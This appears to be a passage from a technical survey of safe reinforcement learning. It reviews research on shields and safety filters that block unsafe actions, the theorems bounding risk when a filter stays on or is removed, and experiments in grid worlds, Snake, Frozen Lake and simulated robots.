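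They recommend keeping the shield on after training, whether or not the agent was penalized for unsafe proposals. An agent trained without penalties is likely to keep making unsafe proposals as part of its final policy, and penalties don't guarantee that it unlearns them all.

### The MiniGridSafe experiments

Until recently, using a probabilistic shield meant writing a model in a specialist language and connecting the result to the learning software by hand. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) released a Python library that automates most of this work. They also released MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery floors and moving adversaries. The software generates the model for each grid world, so it always matches the environment.

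In one of these worlds, the agent must cross slippery tiles near lava to reach a goal. It slips north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with a probability of 0.1. It gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for landing in the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and with no shield, and averaged five runs of each. The shields removed unsafe actions before the agent chose.

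With either threshold, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward, but they kept falling into the lava throughout training. Their reward was therefore a poor measure of their safety, much like the Pong agent's score.

The shields work by keeping the agent at a distance from the lava. As a rough guide, the probability of two slips in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and of three is 0.001, so the stricter threshold should keep the agent about one tile further away. A few accidents still happened because neither threshold is zero.

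In a second world, an adversary patrols the grid and the agent must reach the goal without being caught. This time the threshold was 0, and the shield assumed that the adversary would always make the worst move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low.

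These results are encouraging, but the setting was favourable because the worlds are tiny and the shields had perfect models of them. The software has to list every state individually, which rules out large environments for now. The comparison also doesn't show how the shielded agents would behave without their shields.

### When there is no model

For most real tasks, nobody has a model to give the shield. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build a model from the agent's history as it trains. Their program looks for situations in which the same sequences of actions have had the same results, and treats those situations as one. The shield can then block an action the agent has never tried in a particular situation if that action caused harm in a matching one.

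A standard algorithm for this merged situations too readily, so the shield often blocked safe actions early in training, when there was little data. Waga and colleagues therefore required longer stretches of matching evidence before merging. They also let the agent take any action for which there was no evidence yet. The agents had significantly fewer accidents in training, but this shield no longer gives an absolute guarantee, because the first accident of each kind can still happen.

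*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar approach to environments that involve chance. The agent crosses slippery grids with pits. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new model from all the agent's experience so far and computes a new shield. The shield blocks any action whose chance of staying safe over the next two steps is less than 95% of the safest action's. This always leaves at least one action, but it can be lenient. In the earlier wet-floor example, it would allow all three actions.

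During training, the program treats actions with unknown effects as harmless, since the agent could not explore otherwise. In the final shield, it treats them as harmful. The agents regularly fell into pits in the early episodes. After that, the shield's risk estimates are only as accurate as the training experience allows, so designers cannot be sure that the shield enforces the limit they choose.

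Brorholt and colleagues start with more knowledge, assuming that the designers know which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. As the agent explores, the program counts how often each state follows each action, estimates a range for each probability, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield uses the worst values in those ranges and an optimistic one uses the best. For example, if an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

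The cautious shield cannot distinguish an action that the agent has hardly tried from one that is known to be dangerous. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that could show the rarely tried action to be harmless. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent's random exploratory moves, which make up 5% of its steps, bypass the shield. These moves are therefore unprotected, and they are the same kind of random moves that sent the corridor robot down the stairs. The researchers' default method of estimating the ranges also has no statistical guarantee. Another method they tried does have one, but it needs more data, and its estimates sometimes never became precise enough to be useful.

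Learned shields still made agents much safer on some tasks. In one, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, which can drag it in. Without a shield, the trained agent broke the safety rule in 99.2% of episodes. With a learned shield, the figure was about 4%, roughly the same as with a shield that had the true probabilities. But the agent with the learned shield earned an average reward of only 8.3, compared with 19.9 when the shield had the true probabilities.

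How far ahead the shield looks also makes a big difference. The table compares the gravity task with crossroads, a task in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
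| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps or fewer did not change the agent's choice, because too much of the danger lay beyond that horizon.

The learned shield did worse on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where the trained agent still broke the rule in about 8% of episodes. Once the agent had found a tolerable route, the routes it had explored less looked riskier, so the cautious shield kept it on the familiar route even though a safer one may have existed. In three of the five test environments, the agent's reward also dropped temporarily when the first updated shield took over. A shield with a changing threshold can disrupt learning in a similar way.

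Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep a statistical guarantee by gathering the data before the agent starts learning. They use a simulator to sample each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times. They use these samples to calculate ranges that contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence, then build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. In their tests, these shields met the required level of safety, while shields built from simple averages often fell short with small or moderate numbers of samples.

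Caution was a drawback here too on one version of Pac-Man, where small samples left such wide ranges that no shield could meet the requirement. The guarantee also covers the agent only after somebody has tried every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. That is acceptable in a simulator, but the simulator's probabilities then have to match the real world's.

### Do shields slow learning down?

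Critics often complain that shields hinder exploration. An agent may need to see some bad outcomes to learn its task, and it cannot discover a good route that the shield always blocks.

In many published tests, however, the shielded agents learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues found this with the water tank and with a simulated car. The car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield controlled when a submarine could surface and did not affect the agent's performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone. The shielded and unshielded agents eventually earned similar rewards, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time.

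When a shield speeds up learning, it probably does so because accidents would otherwise often end episodes before the agent reaches anything rewarding. Tappler and colleagues' maze results fit this explanation. In one set of mazes, the direct path to the goal ran past pits. In a medium-sized maze from this set, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still could not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In another set, where the pits were probably further from the best paths, the shield made hardly any difference.

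The complaint is stronger when the shield is too strict. In another test by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to fly past buildings in a wind that could push it off course. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned faster and reached a higher final reward than it did without a shield. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly all the way around a building, and its final reward was lower.

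A strict shield also hinders learning when it has to learn its own model. When Brorholt and colleagues stopped letting exploratory moves bypass the shield, the agents missed better routes in two of the five environments. Some high-scoring routes should be blocked, however, because they are unsafe. On the gravity task, the unshielded agent scored an average of 30.4, far more than any shielded agent, by breaking the safety rule in almost every episode.

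Many of the comparisons that favour shields are a little unfair, because the designers gave a correct model of the dangers to the shield but not to the unshielded agent. An agent that starts with more information would be expected to learn faster. The maze results of Tappler and colleagues are therefore more informative, since their shield had to learn about the pits from the agent's own falls.

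## What can be proved about a permanent safety filter and a removable one

Most of the shielded agents in the last section learned well, but tests on a few small tasks cannot establish whether a gate must eventually reduce an agent's performance, or how the agent would behave without it. Two theorems address these questions. One shows that an agent behind an ideal, permanent safety filter can eventually do as well as any agent that never fails. The other puts an upper bound on how dangerous an agent can be once its gate is switched off after training. Both apply to continuous control, where states and actions are quantities such as speed and torque, so the states cannot all be listed.

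### The largest safe set and the perfect filter

If a cart can brake by at most 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second. At that speed and 1.5 metres from a wall, it has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. A filter therefore has to act before a failure becomes unavoidable, as the water tank's shield does.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the set of states that such a filter should protect, written Ω*, as the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures. A set is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, the agent can stay in the set forever, regardless of chance. For the cart, Ω* consists of every combination of distance d and approach speed v for which d is at least v²/2. Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy starting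 outside Ω* can guarantee avoiding failure, so no filter could protect a larger set.

An action is safe in state s if every state it could lead to is still in Ω*. A perfect filter φ takes the state and the proposed action, and returns the action to carry out. It has to meet two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

A perfect filter would let the cart race towards the wall and start braking at the last possible moment. A filter that always kept the cart 5 metres away would meet the first condition but not the second.

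### The filter as part of the environment

The proof works by treating the filter as part of the world the agent is learning about. In this filtered environment, the transition probabilities and rewards are

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The agent needs no information about the filter. It simply finds that pressing the accelerator close to the wall slows the cart down.

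The theorem makes three claims:

1. The agent stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses and however bad its policy is.
2. If an algorithm provably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards, it also converges in the filtered environment.
3. Suppose a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment. Running that policy through the same filter then gives a return within ε of the best that any policy could achieve in the original environment without ever risking a failure.

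The first claim follows from the definitions, because the agent starts in Ω* and every action it carries out keeps it there. The second holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the existing proof of convergence applies.

For the third claim, Oh and colleagues compare two equations. The best achievable value V in the filtered environment satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

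where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The filter never returns an unsafe action, and it returns every safe action unchanged. Trying every a therefore produces all the safe actions and no others, and the equation becomes

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

This is the equation for the best policy that never risks a failure in the original environment. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the two best values are equal. This step fails if the filter is overcautious, because such a filter never returns some safe actions, and the best policy may need one of them.

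The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect and does not change during training. If the filter changed, P_φ would change too, and the convergence proofs would no longer apply. Moving intervention thresholds, which a later section covers, have this effect. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in Ω*, that the environment's own dynamics stay fixed, and that the algorithm explores the filtered environment as thoroughly as its original proof requires. The third claim is about the policy and the filter together, so the filter has to remain in place at deployment.

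The second claim also has limited practical use, because existing convergence proofs mostly cover simplified algorithms, such as those that store a separate value for every state and action. An agent built from large neural networks usually has no such guarantee to begin with.

### Why an optimal policy can still need its filter

In the last section, the corridor robot kept proposing to step off the edge when the shield moved it forward instead and the learner credited the proposed action with the result. The theorem does not rule this out. With the filter in place, proposing to step off the edge earns the same return as proposing to move forward, so if proposing to move forward is optimal, proposing to step off the edge is too.

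In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and the same reward, so the agent cannot tell a proposal that was nearly safe from one that was far from safe. They call this problem action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which earlier studies they review often found to work better than a constant penalty or none.

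They also compare two ways of including the filter in training. One treats it as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. The other makes it the last layer of the policy, so the learning signal passes back through it. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies, that approach matched or beat the other in a range of environments.

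The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like Könighofer and colleagues, advises crediting the executed action. This need not conflict with the filtered environment, where the proposed action gets the credit, because an estimate for "propose moving sideways" can be accurate while the filter is on and becomes wrong only when the filter is removed. The textbook also warns that a policy may come to rely on a filter used in training, even if the executed actions get the credit.

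### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They could not compute Ω* exactly because the usual numerical method cannot handle more than about six continuous dimensions, and the simulated car had 40 sensor readings in one task and 72 in the other. Instead, they trained a fallback policy to avoid failures and a network to estimate how safe each situation is, and built two filters from them.

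The value-based filter allows the proposed action if the network's estimate is good enough. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and checks whether the car almost stops at any point. A stationary car in these tasks can stay safe indefinitely, so a successful simulation shows that a safe way out exists. If the fallback policy is poor, the filter may block safe actions. The rollout-based filter is therefore reliable but not necessarily perfect, and the tests show how well the theorem's third claim holds for such a filter.

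In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward by driving fast along a circle while staying inside a wall. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. They compared the filtered agents with an unfiltered agent that used the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, and whose episodes ended at the first violation. They also compared them with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep violations within a set limit on average.

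The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or the unfiltered agent had. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and the unfiltered agent had the most on Circle.

The filters did not reduce the final scores. On Goal, the two filtered agents reached nearly identical returns, which CPO matched only after much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and scored clearly higher than the others, probably because an inexperienced car driving fast near the circle often hits the wall, and the filter prevented those wasted attempts. On Goal, the shortest path often avoided the obstacles, so the filter had less to prevent.

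These violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. They leave out any failures during the fallback policy's earlier training, which took 2 million simulator steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. The researchers also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations. The best threshold differed between tasks, at 0.4 on Goal and 0.1 on Circle. On a real robot, someone would have to find the threshold without testing bad values that lead to crashes.

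### A gate that compares risks

The second theorem comes from Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their method, SAILR, is meant to produce an agent that is safe with the gate switched off. This matters when the gate depends on something available only during training, such as a powerful computer that plans ahead.

SAILR starts with a backup policy μ, such as braking to a stop. This policy has to be reasonably safe from the usual starting point, but it can be useless at the task. Let Q̄(s, a) be the estimated risk of eventual failure if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes over, with later failures discounted. Let Q̄(s, μ) be the risk if the backup policy takes over immediately. The gate blocks the proposed action when the difference between them exceeds an intervention threshold η:

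Ā(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

Such a difference is called an advantage function. Suppose the cart is close to the wall, and the risk of a crash is 2% if it brakes now, 2.5% if it coasts for one more step, and 9% if it accelerates. The differences are 0, 0.005 and 0.07. With η = 0.01, the gate allows coasting and blocks accelerating. A gate that blocked every action with a risk above 1% would block all three, including braking.

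The comparison always leaves at least one action available, because the least risky action cannot be riskier than the backup policy. But if the backup policy is certain to fail, no action can look worse, so the gate stops intervening and offers no protection. Wagener and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the agent is then free to try to avoid a failure that the backup policy cannot.

### Treating every intervention as the end

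When the gate blocks an action, the backup policy takes over and steers the agent to safety, but the learning algorithm receives data in which the run ends at the blocked action, with a penalty and no further reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from this altered data. A SAILR agent therefore loses everything it could have earned in the rest of the run, while an agent in the filtered environment of Oh and colleagues can keep earning rewards after a correction.

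For a penalty of −1 and rewards between 0 and 1, Wagener and colleagues prove that

risk without the gate ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Here Q̄(start, μ) is the backup policy's estimated risk from the start, σ accounts for risk estimates that are too optimistic at each step, and ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible in the altered training problem.

The proof first bounds the risk with the gate on, then the extra risk from removing it. With the gate on, each executed action adds at most η to the backup policy's risk, apart from estimation errors. Over a whole run, these additions total at most (σ + η)/(1 − γ). A run that would never have triggered the gate goes the same way without it, so the extra risk comes only from runs that would have triggered it. A near-optimal policy can't have many such runs, because each one incurs the penalty. With a penalty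 of −1, their probability is at most ε.

Suppose γ = 0.99, the backup policy has a 1% risk, the risk estimates are exact, η = 0.0005 and ε = 0.02. The bound on the risk of failure without the gate is then 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.08, or 8%.

The bound quickly becomes useless with less favourable numbers. Wagener and colleagues used thresholds as high as 0.08 and 0.2 in their experiments, which alone add 8 and 20 to the bound, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a sharper inequality within their proof would allow failure risks of about 89% and 95% at those thresholds. The ε term can also make the bound useless. With γ = 0.99, the return can be as high as 100, and a policy that falls 1 point short of the best already has a bound of at least 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what makes an agent safe without its gate than for certifying a particular robot.

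A second bound limits the loss in performance. The trained policy can fall short of any other policy by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the other policy would trigger the gate, plus ε. If γ = 0.99 and the best safe policy would trigger the gate in 1% of runs, the trained policy can fall short of it by at most 2 points plus ε.

### When the agent prefers to be stopped

The safety bound also requires that wherever the gate can block an action, the agent has another action that the gate would allow. SAILR's comparison rule ensures this if the backup policy uses only actions available to the agent, but other gates may not ensure it.

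Wagener and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a safe path with zero reward or earn 1 point by stepping into a dead end where every action is unsafe. In the dead end, the gate ends the run with a penalty of −1. Because the penalty comes one step later, it is discounted to −0.99, so the agent gains 0.01 by going in. An agent that learns to do this will fail every time once the gate is removed.

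A larger penalty would fix this example, but not one with a longer route into the dead end. If the penalty comes 300 steps after the reward, even a penalty of −10 is discounted to about −0.5. Very large penalties also make learning unstable. An agent trained with a gate that acts too late can thus learn to enter dangerous situations, even though the gate prevents every accident during training.

### SAILR with the gate switched off

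Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the learning algorithm. The first, a point robot, earned rewards for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. Its backup policy braked to a halt. The second, a two-legged running robot called a half-cheetah, earned rewards for speed but had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. They ran the point robot with 10 random seeds and the half-cheetah with 8.

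The experiments compared SAILR with CPO and with two methods that penalize violations by an adjustable amount. On the point robot, SAILR had fewer violations and performed better at deployment than all three, whether it estimated risk with a neural network, an accurate model, or a model that assumed half the robot's true mass. On the half-cheetah, it reduced training violations by orders of magnitude and earned about as much reward as CPO after training.

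One version for the half-cheetah used a simple gate that predicted only the next step and intervened if the height would leave the range from 0.4 to 0.9. The agent had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe without the gate. The other versions planned 16 steps ahead, and their agents were consistently safe without the gate. Wagener and colleagues think the simple gate probably left the agent with no allowed action in some states, as in the dead-end example.

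Further tests fit this explanation. The agent learned to be safe with any penalty above zero when trained with the 16-step gate, but needed a fairly large penalty with the simple gate. In general, larger penalties made the agents safer after training but lowered their returns.

The quality of the risk estimates also mattered. In the main experiments, the gate counted being close to a violation as partly unsafe, which made it more cautious. Without this margin, the point robot stayed safe in training and earned high returns only with an accurate model. When the model had the wrong mass, violations accumulated and learning became unstable.

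### How independent each agent is

The two results differ most in how far safety depends on what the agent has learned.

| | Oh and colleagues | Wagener and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate after training | Stays on | Comes off |
| Promise about safety | No failures | A limit on the risk of failure |
| Main requirement | A perfect filter that does not change | A fairly safe backup policy, good risk estimates and an allowed alternative to every blocked action |
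| Effect of a blocked proposal on the learner | It receives the reward for the executed action | The run ends with a penalty |
| If the agent learns poorly | It performs badly but stays safe | It may perform badly and be unsafe |

With a permanent perfect filter, even an untrained policy is safe, but the theorem doesn't show that any policy is safe without the filter. SAILR can train an agent to be safe without the filter, but only if the agent learns the altered task nearly perfectly. The bound also covers only a policy that has stopped learning. If the agent keeps training after the filter is removed, it could forget what is dangerous, as the Pong agent did.

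In the special case where the best policy never fails, and SAILR uses exact risks, the safest possible backup policy and a threshold of zero, the gate never interferes with that policy. An agent that learned it could in principle do without the gate and lose no performance, but learning it depends on training going almost perfectly.

Engineers sometimes remove a filter without a guarantee that the policy is safe on its own. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combined a filter with a safety reward in simulation, then had a real humanoid robot climb stairs and avoid obstacles with the filter off. Their theorem covers the filter's behavior when simulated time advances in steps, but not the policy without the filter.

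### Training a policy to work with its filter

An agent can learn to make good use of a permanent safety filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Turning Safety into Competence* with four-legged robots playing a touchdown game. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

S2C first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to force accidents. It then freezes the filter and trains the playing policy behind it, with no penalty for interventions. In a tournament of nine methods, S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90%. The other eight were four standard ways of training for safety, each with and without the same filter added at deployment.

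Adding the filter afterwards raised those four methods' share of games free of violations by up to 22.4 percentage points. But their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, and all stayed well below S2C's. In a second game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter afterwards lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by roughly 10 to 22 points, even though the filter prevents violations and a violation loses the game. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections made them play worse.

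The S2C robots learned feints and sudden turns earlier than the others, apparently because the filter braked or steadied them whenever they got into danger. This helps while the filter is on, but the policy may come to depend on the filter and never learn to brake for itself. The tournament did not include S2C robots with the filter off.

Wu and colleagues also extend Oh and colleagues' theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, then neither could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The result does not cover reckless opponents, and guarantees for imperfect filters remain an open question. The learned filter was imperfect, since about one game in ten still included a violation. In ten attacking trials against a human, the real robot scored seven touchdowns and avoided violations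 in eight trials.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of training with the filter more directly. On a version of the Circle task, their agent earned an average return of 19.2 with no violations. When they left the filter out of the policy's training but still used it to correct actions, the return fell to 9.0 and the share of safe runs to 98.4%. A new policy trained behind a frozen copy of the finished filter earned 18.5 with no violations. This supports the idea that designers can build a filter once and train different policies behind it.

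They also trained a simulated humanoid to walk without entering areas that represented people. A policy trained without a filter stayed out in 80.4% of runs, while the filtered one stayed out in 99.95% and kept 97% of the return. In a harder test, a push at the start sometimes left the robot with no safe action, a situation that a perfect filter never has to handle. The FAITH filter then aims for the least harmful action, and the robot learned to fall away from the protected area. It stayed out in 85.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the unfiltered policy. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem of Oh and colleagues to motivate their design but state that it gives no guarantee for a learned filter. Their filter also changes during training, although it stays fixed within each policy update.

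Neither S2C nor FAITH penalizes the policy for being corrected, so training discourages corrections only when they lower the policy's return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds an "anticipation loss", which trains the policy to propose actions close to those the filter would choose. This loss is meant to make corrections rarer and smaller while the filter is on, but it also gives the policy some of the safety training it would need if the filter were removed.

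## Experiments that take the protection away after training

SAILR's bound is of little use unless the agent has learned almost perfectly, so several research groups have tested safety more directly by training an agent behind a gate, switching the gate off and counting the failures. The most informative tests also include agents trained without a gate, since agents can also learn caution from real accidents.

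### Playing Snake without the shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent finishes. A snake that runs into its own body or the other snake's loses, so a player can also win by cutting the opponent off. The learning agent played against a snake that had already learned the game.

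The agent had a probabilistic shield that looked 15 steps ahead and blocked risky corridors at each crossing. The software calculated the risks in less than a second, while the agent's snake was still on its way to the crossing. Doing this during the game avoided having to analyse every possible position of both snakes in advance.

The main test used rewards that encouraged recklessness. The agent got 10 points for an apple and 100 for winning, and lost 100 for losing and 50 for a tie, so it paid to go after the other snake. Könighofer and colleagues trained this agent for 270,000 steps in each of four ways:

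- with no shield
- with a strict shield (a threshold of 0.01) that gave no feedback about blocked actions
- with the same strict shield and a penalty of 100 points for every blocked action, as much as for losing a game
- with a lenient shield (a threshold of 0.5) and the same penalty

Each of the four policies then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
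| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Lenient shield, penalty | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four policies were about equally good, and none lost a game through a collision. When the shield was removed, the policy trained without one won 43 fewer games, while the other three each won between 143 and 208 fewer.

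Wins are only a rough measure of safety, because a snake can also lose by eating too slowly. But Könighofer and colleagues also paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield, and the agent trained without a shield had the fewest collisions in those games too. The result was the same for a more cautious agent, which earned 30 points per apple and nothing for cutting off its opponent.

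During training, by contrast, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one, so anyone choosing a policy by training reward would have rejected the one that was safest without a shield.

### Why the penalties taught so little

The agent without penalties understandably did poorly, since it had no evidence about the blocked corridors. The failure of the penalties is more surprising.

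Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early. A shielded agent loses 100 points for choosing a corridor where a collision might happen several steps later, while an unshielded agent loses them when it collides. The penalty is also the same whether the risk is 2% or 90%, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous a corridor is.

Comparing the two thresholds gives a rough check of this explanation. The lenient shield blocks a corridor only when a collision is more likely than not, so its penalties are more closely tied to real danger. If early penalties were the main problem, the agent trained with this shield should have been safer without protection. It won 741 games, while the agent trained with the strict shield won 776. That gap could be due to chance, but the cautious agent also had clearly fewer collisions after training with the strict shield and penalties than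 with the lenient shield and penalties. However, a lenient shield also gives fewer penalties to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early penalties.

A better explanation may be that the agent never experiences the situations the shield keeps it out of. When the shield stops it from turning into a dangerous corridor, the agent learns that the turn carries a 100-point penalty, but it gets no practice at escaping the corridor with the other snake approaching. Once the shield is removed, a single wrong turn puts it in a position unlike any in its training. The agent trained without a shield had been in such positions many times and had lost many games there. The Snake experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the other one, but some later experiments can.

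### Switching the shield off gradually

Letting a few of the agent's unsafe actions through is one way to show it these outcomes. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared this with switching the shield off all at once.

The agents moved through six small grid worlds and could observe only part of their surroundings. In one, the agent has to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. The shield tracks every square where the agent might be and allows only actions that are safe from all of them. This requires knowing which moves are possible in the maze, but not how likely they are.

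The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In two of the four conditions, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000. In one of these, it then switched off completely. In the other, it blocked each unsafe action with a probability p that fell gradually from 1 to 0. When p is 0.95, for example, about one unsafe action in 20 goes through, and the agent receives the environment's penalty. The table shows the number of violations, at most one per episode, averaged over the six worlds.

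| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

After the sudden switch-off, agents failed in almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. After the gradual one, they almost never failed, and their rewards stayed close to those of agents that kept the shield. The figure of 27 is partly due to the protection that remained while p was falling, so the fairer comparison is violations after learning, where the gradual method had about one-hundredth as many.

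The missing experience alone would not explain such a large difference, since agents in both groups eventually met the dangers themselves. Part of the reason may be the learning algorithm, REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when they belong to episodes that turned out well. An agent that suddenly starts failing in half its episodes has fewer good ones to learn from, and its policy may get worse in other ways as it tries to adapt. With a gradual switch-off, each failure comes among many successes, so it is clearer which action to avoid.

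Even after a sudden switch-off, agents had half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield, the opposite of the result in Snake. One difference is that Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after removing the shield, while the Snake policies were frozen. The unshielded agents were also much weaker in the grid worlds. In the maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. Many unshielded agents rarely saw a reward and never learned the task properly. In Snake, the unshielded agent learned to play well, so it had less room to improve with a shield.

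Switching a shield off gradually still requires some real accidents. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is overcautious and the failures it prevents are unfortunate but not critical. In one of their environments, a rover must cross a grid without running out of fuel. The shield sends it back to refuel whenever it might stray too far from a fuel station, so it may need several attempts to reach its goal. If the rover is easy to refuel, an occasional empty tank might be acceptable in exchange for faster trips, but few people would accept a robot occasionally falling down the stairs for the same benefit.

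### A teacher that changes the protection

Protection can also change in kind as the agent improves, as when parents teach a child to ride a bicycle by starting with training wheels, then running alongside, and later relying on knee pads. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea in a method called CISR. At each stage, a teacher program chooses among several forms of protection, each of which moves the agent (the student) to a safe state whenever it gets too close to danger. The teacher does not need to be able to do the student's task.

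A rescue does not reduce the student's reward directly, but there is a limit on how often the student may be rescued. Let r be the limit on the average number of rescues per episode, f the limit on failures that happen despite the protection, and d the limit on failures once the teacher has gone. Turchetta and colleagues prove that any policy that meets the first two limits also meets the third if

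r + f ≤ d

Without the teacher, the student can fail only by passing through a state where the teacher would have rescued it, or in a way that the teacher could not have prevented. The limits on rescues and failures cover these two cases. If d is 0.01, for example, the teacher could allow 8 rescues and 2 failures per 1,000 episodes. This result is simpler than SAILR's bound, but it does not establish whether a student will learn to meet the limits.

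Turchetta and colleagues first tested CISR on a 10 by 10 version of Frozen Lake, where the student slips to one side or the other on 20% of its moves. The teacher had three options. Two were soft resets, which put the student back where it had been one step earlier. One of these took effect right next to a hole, and the other a step further away. The third was a hard reset, which sent the student back to the start.

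To choose between them, the teacher trained 30 students one after another, each with a different plan, and used the results to pick the next plan. Each plan was a sequence of resets, with thresholds for reward and rescue rate that the student had to pass before moving on. Turchetta and colleagues then trained new students with the best plan and tested them without protection.

| Protection in training | Reached the goal without protection | Failures in training |
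| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Soft reset next to holes | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset further away | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| The teacher's best plan | 96.0% | 0 |

The best plan started with soft resets, which helped the student find the goal, and then switched to hard resets, which taught it that a mistake ends the attempt. Students that had only soft resets could recover from a mistake by trying again, which the real lake does not allow, and they stopped improving. Those that had only hard resets went back to the start so often that they never found the goal.

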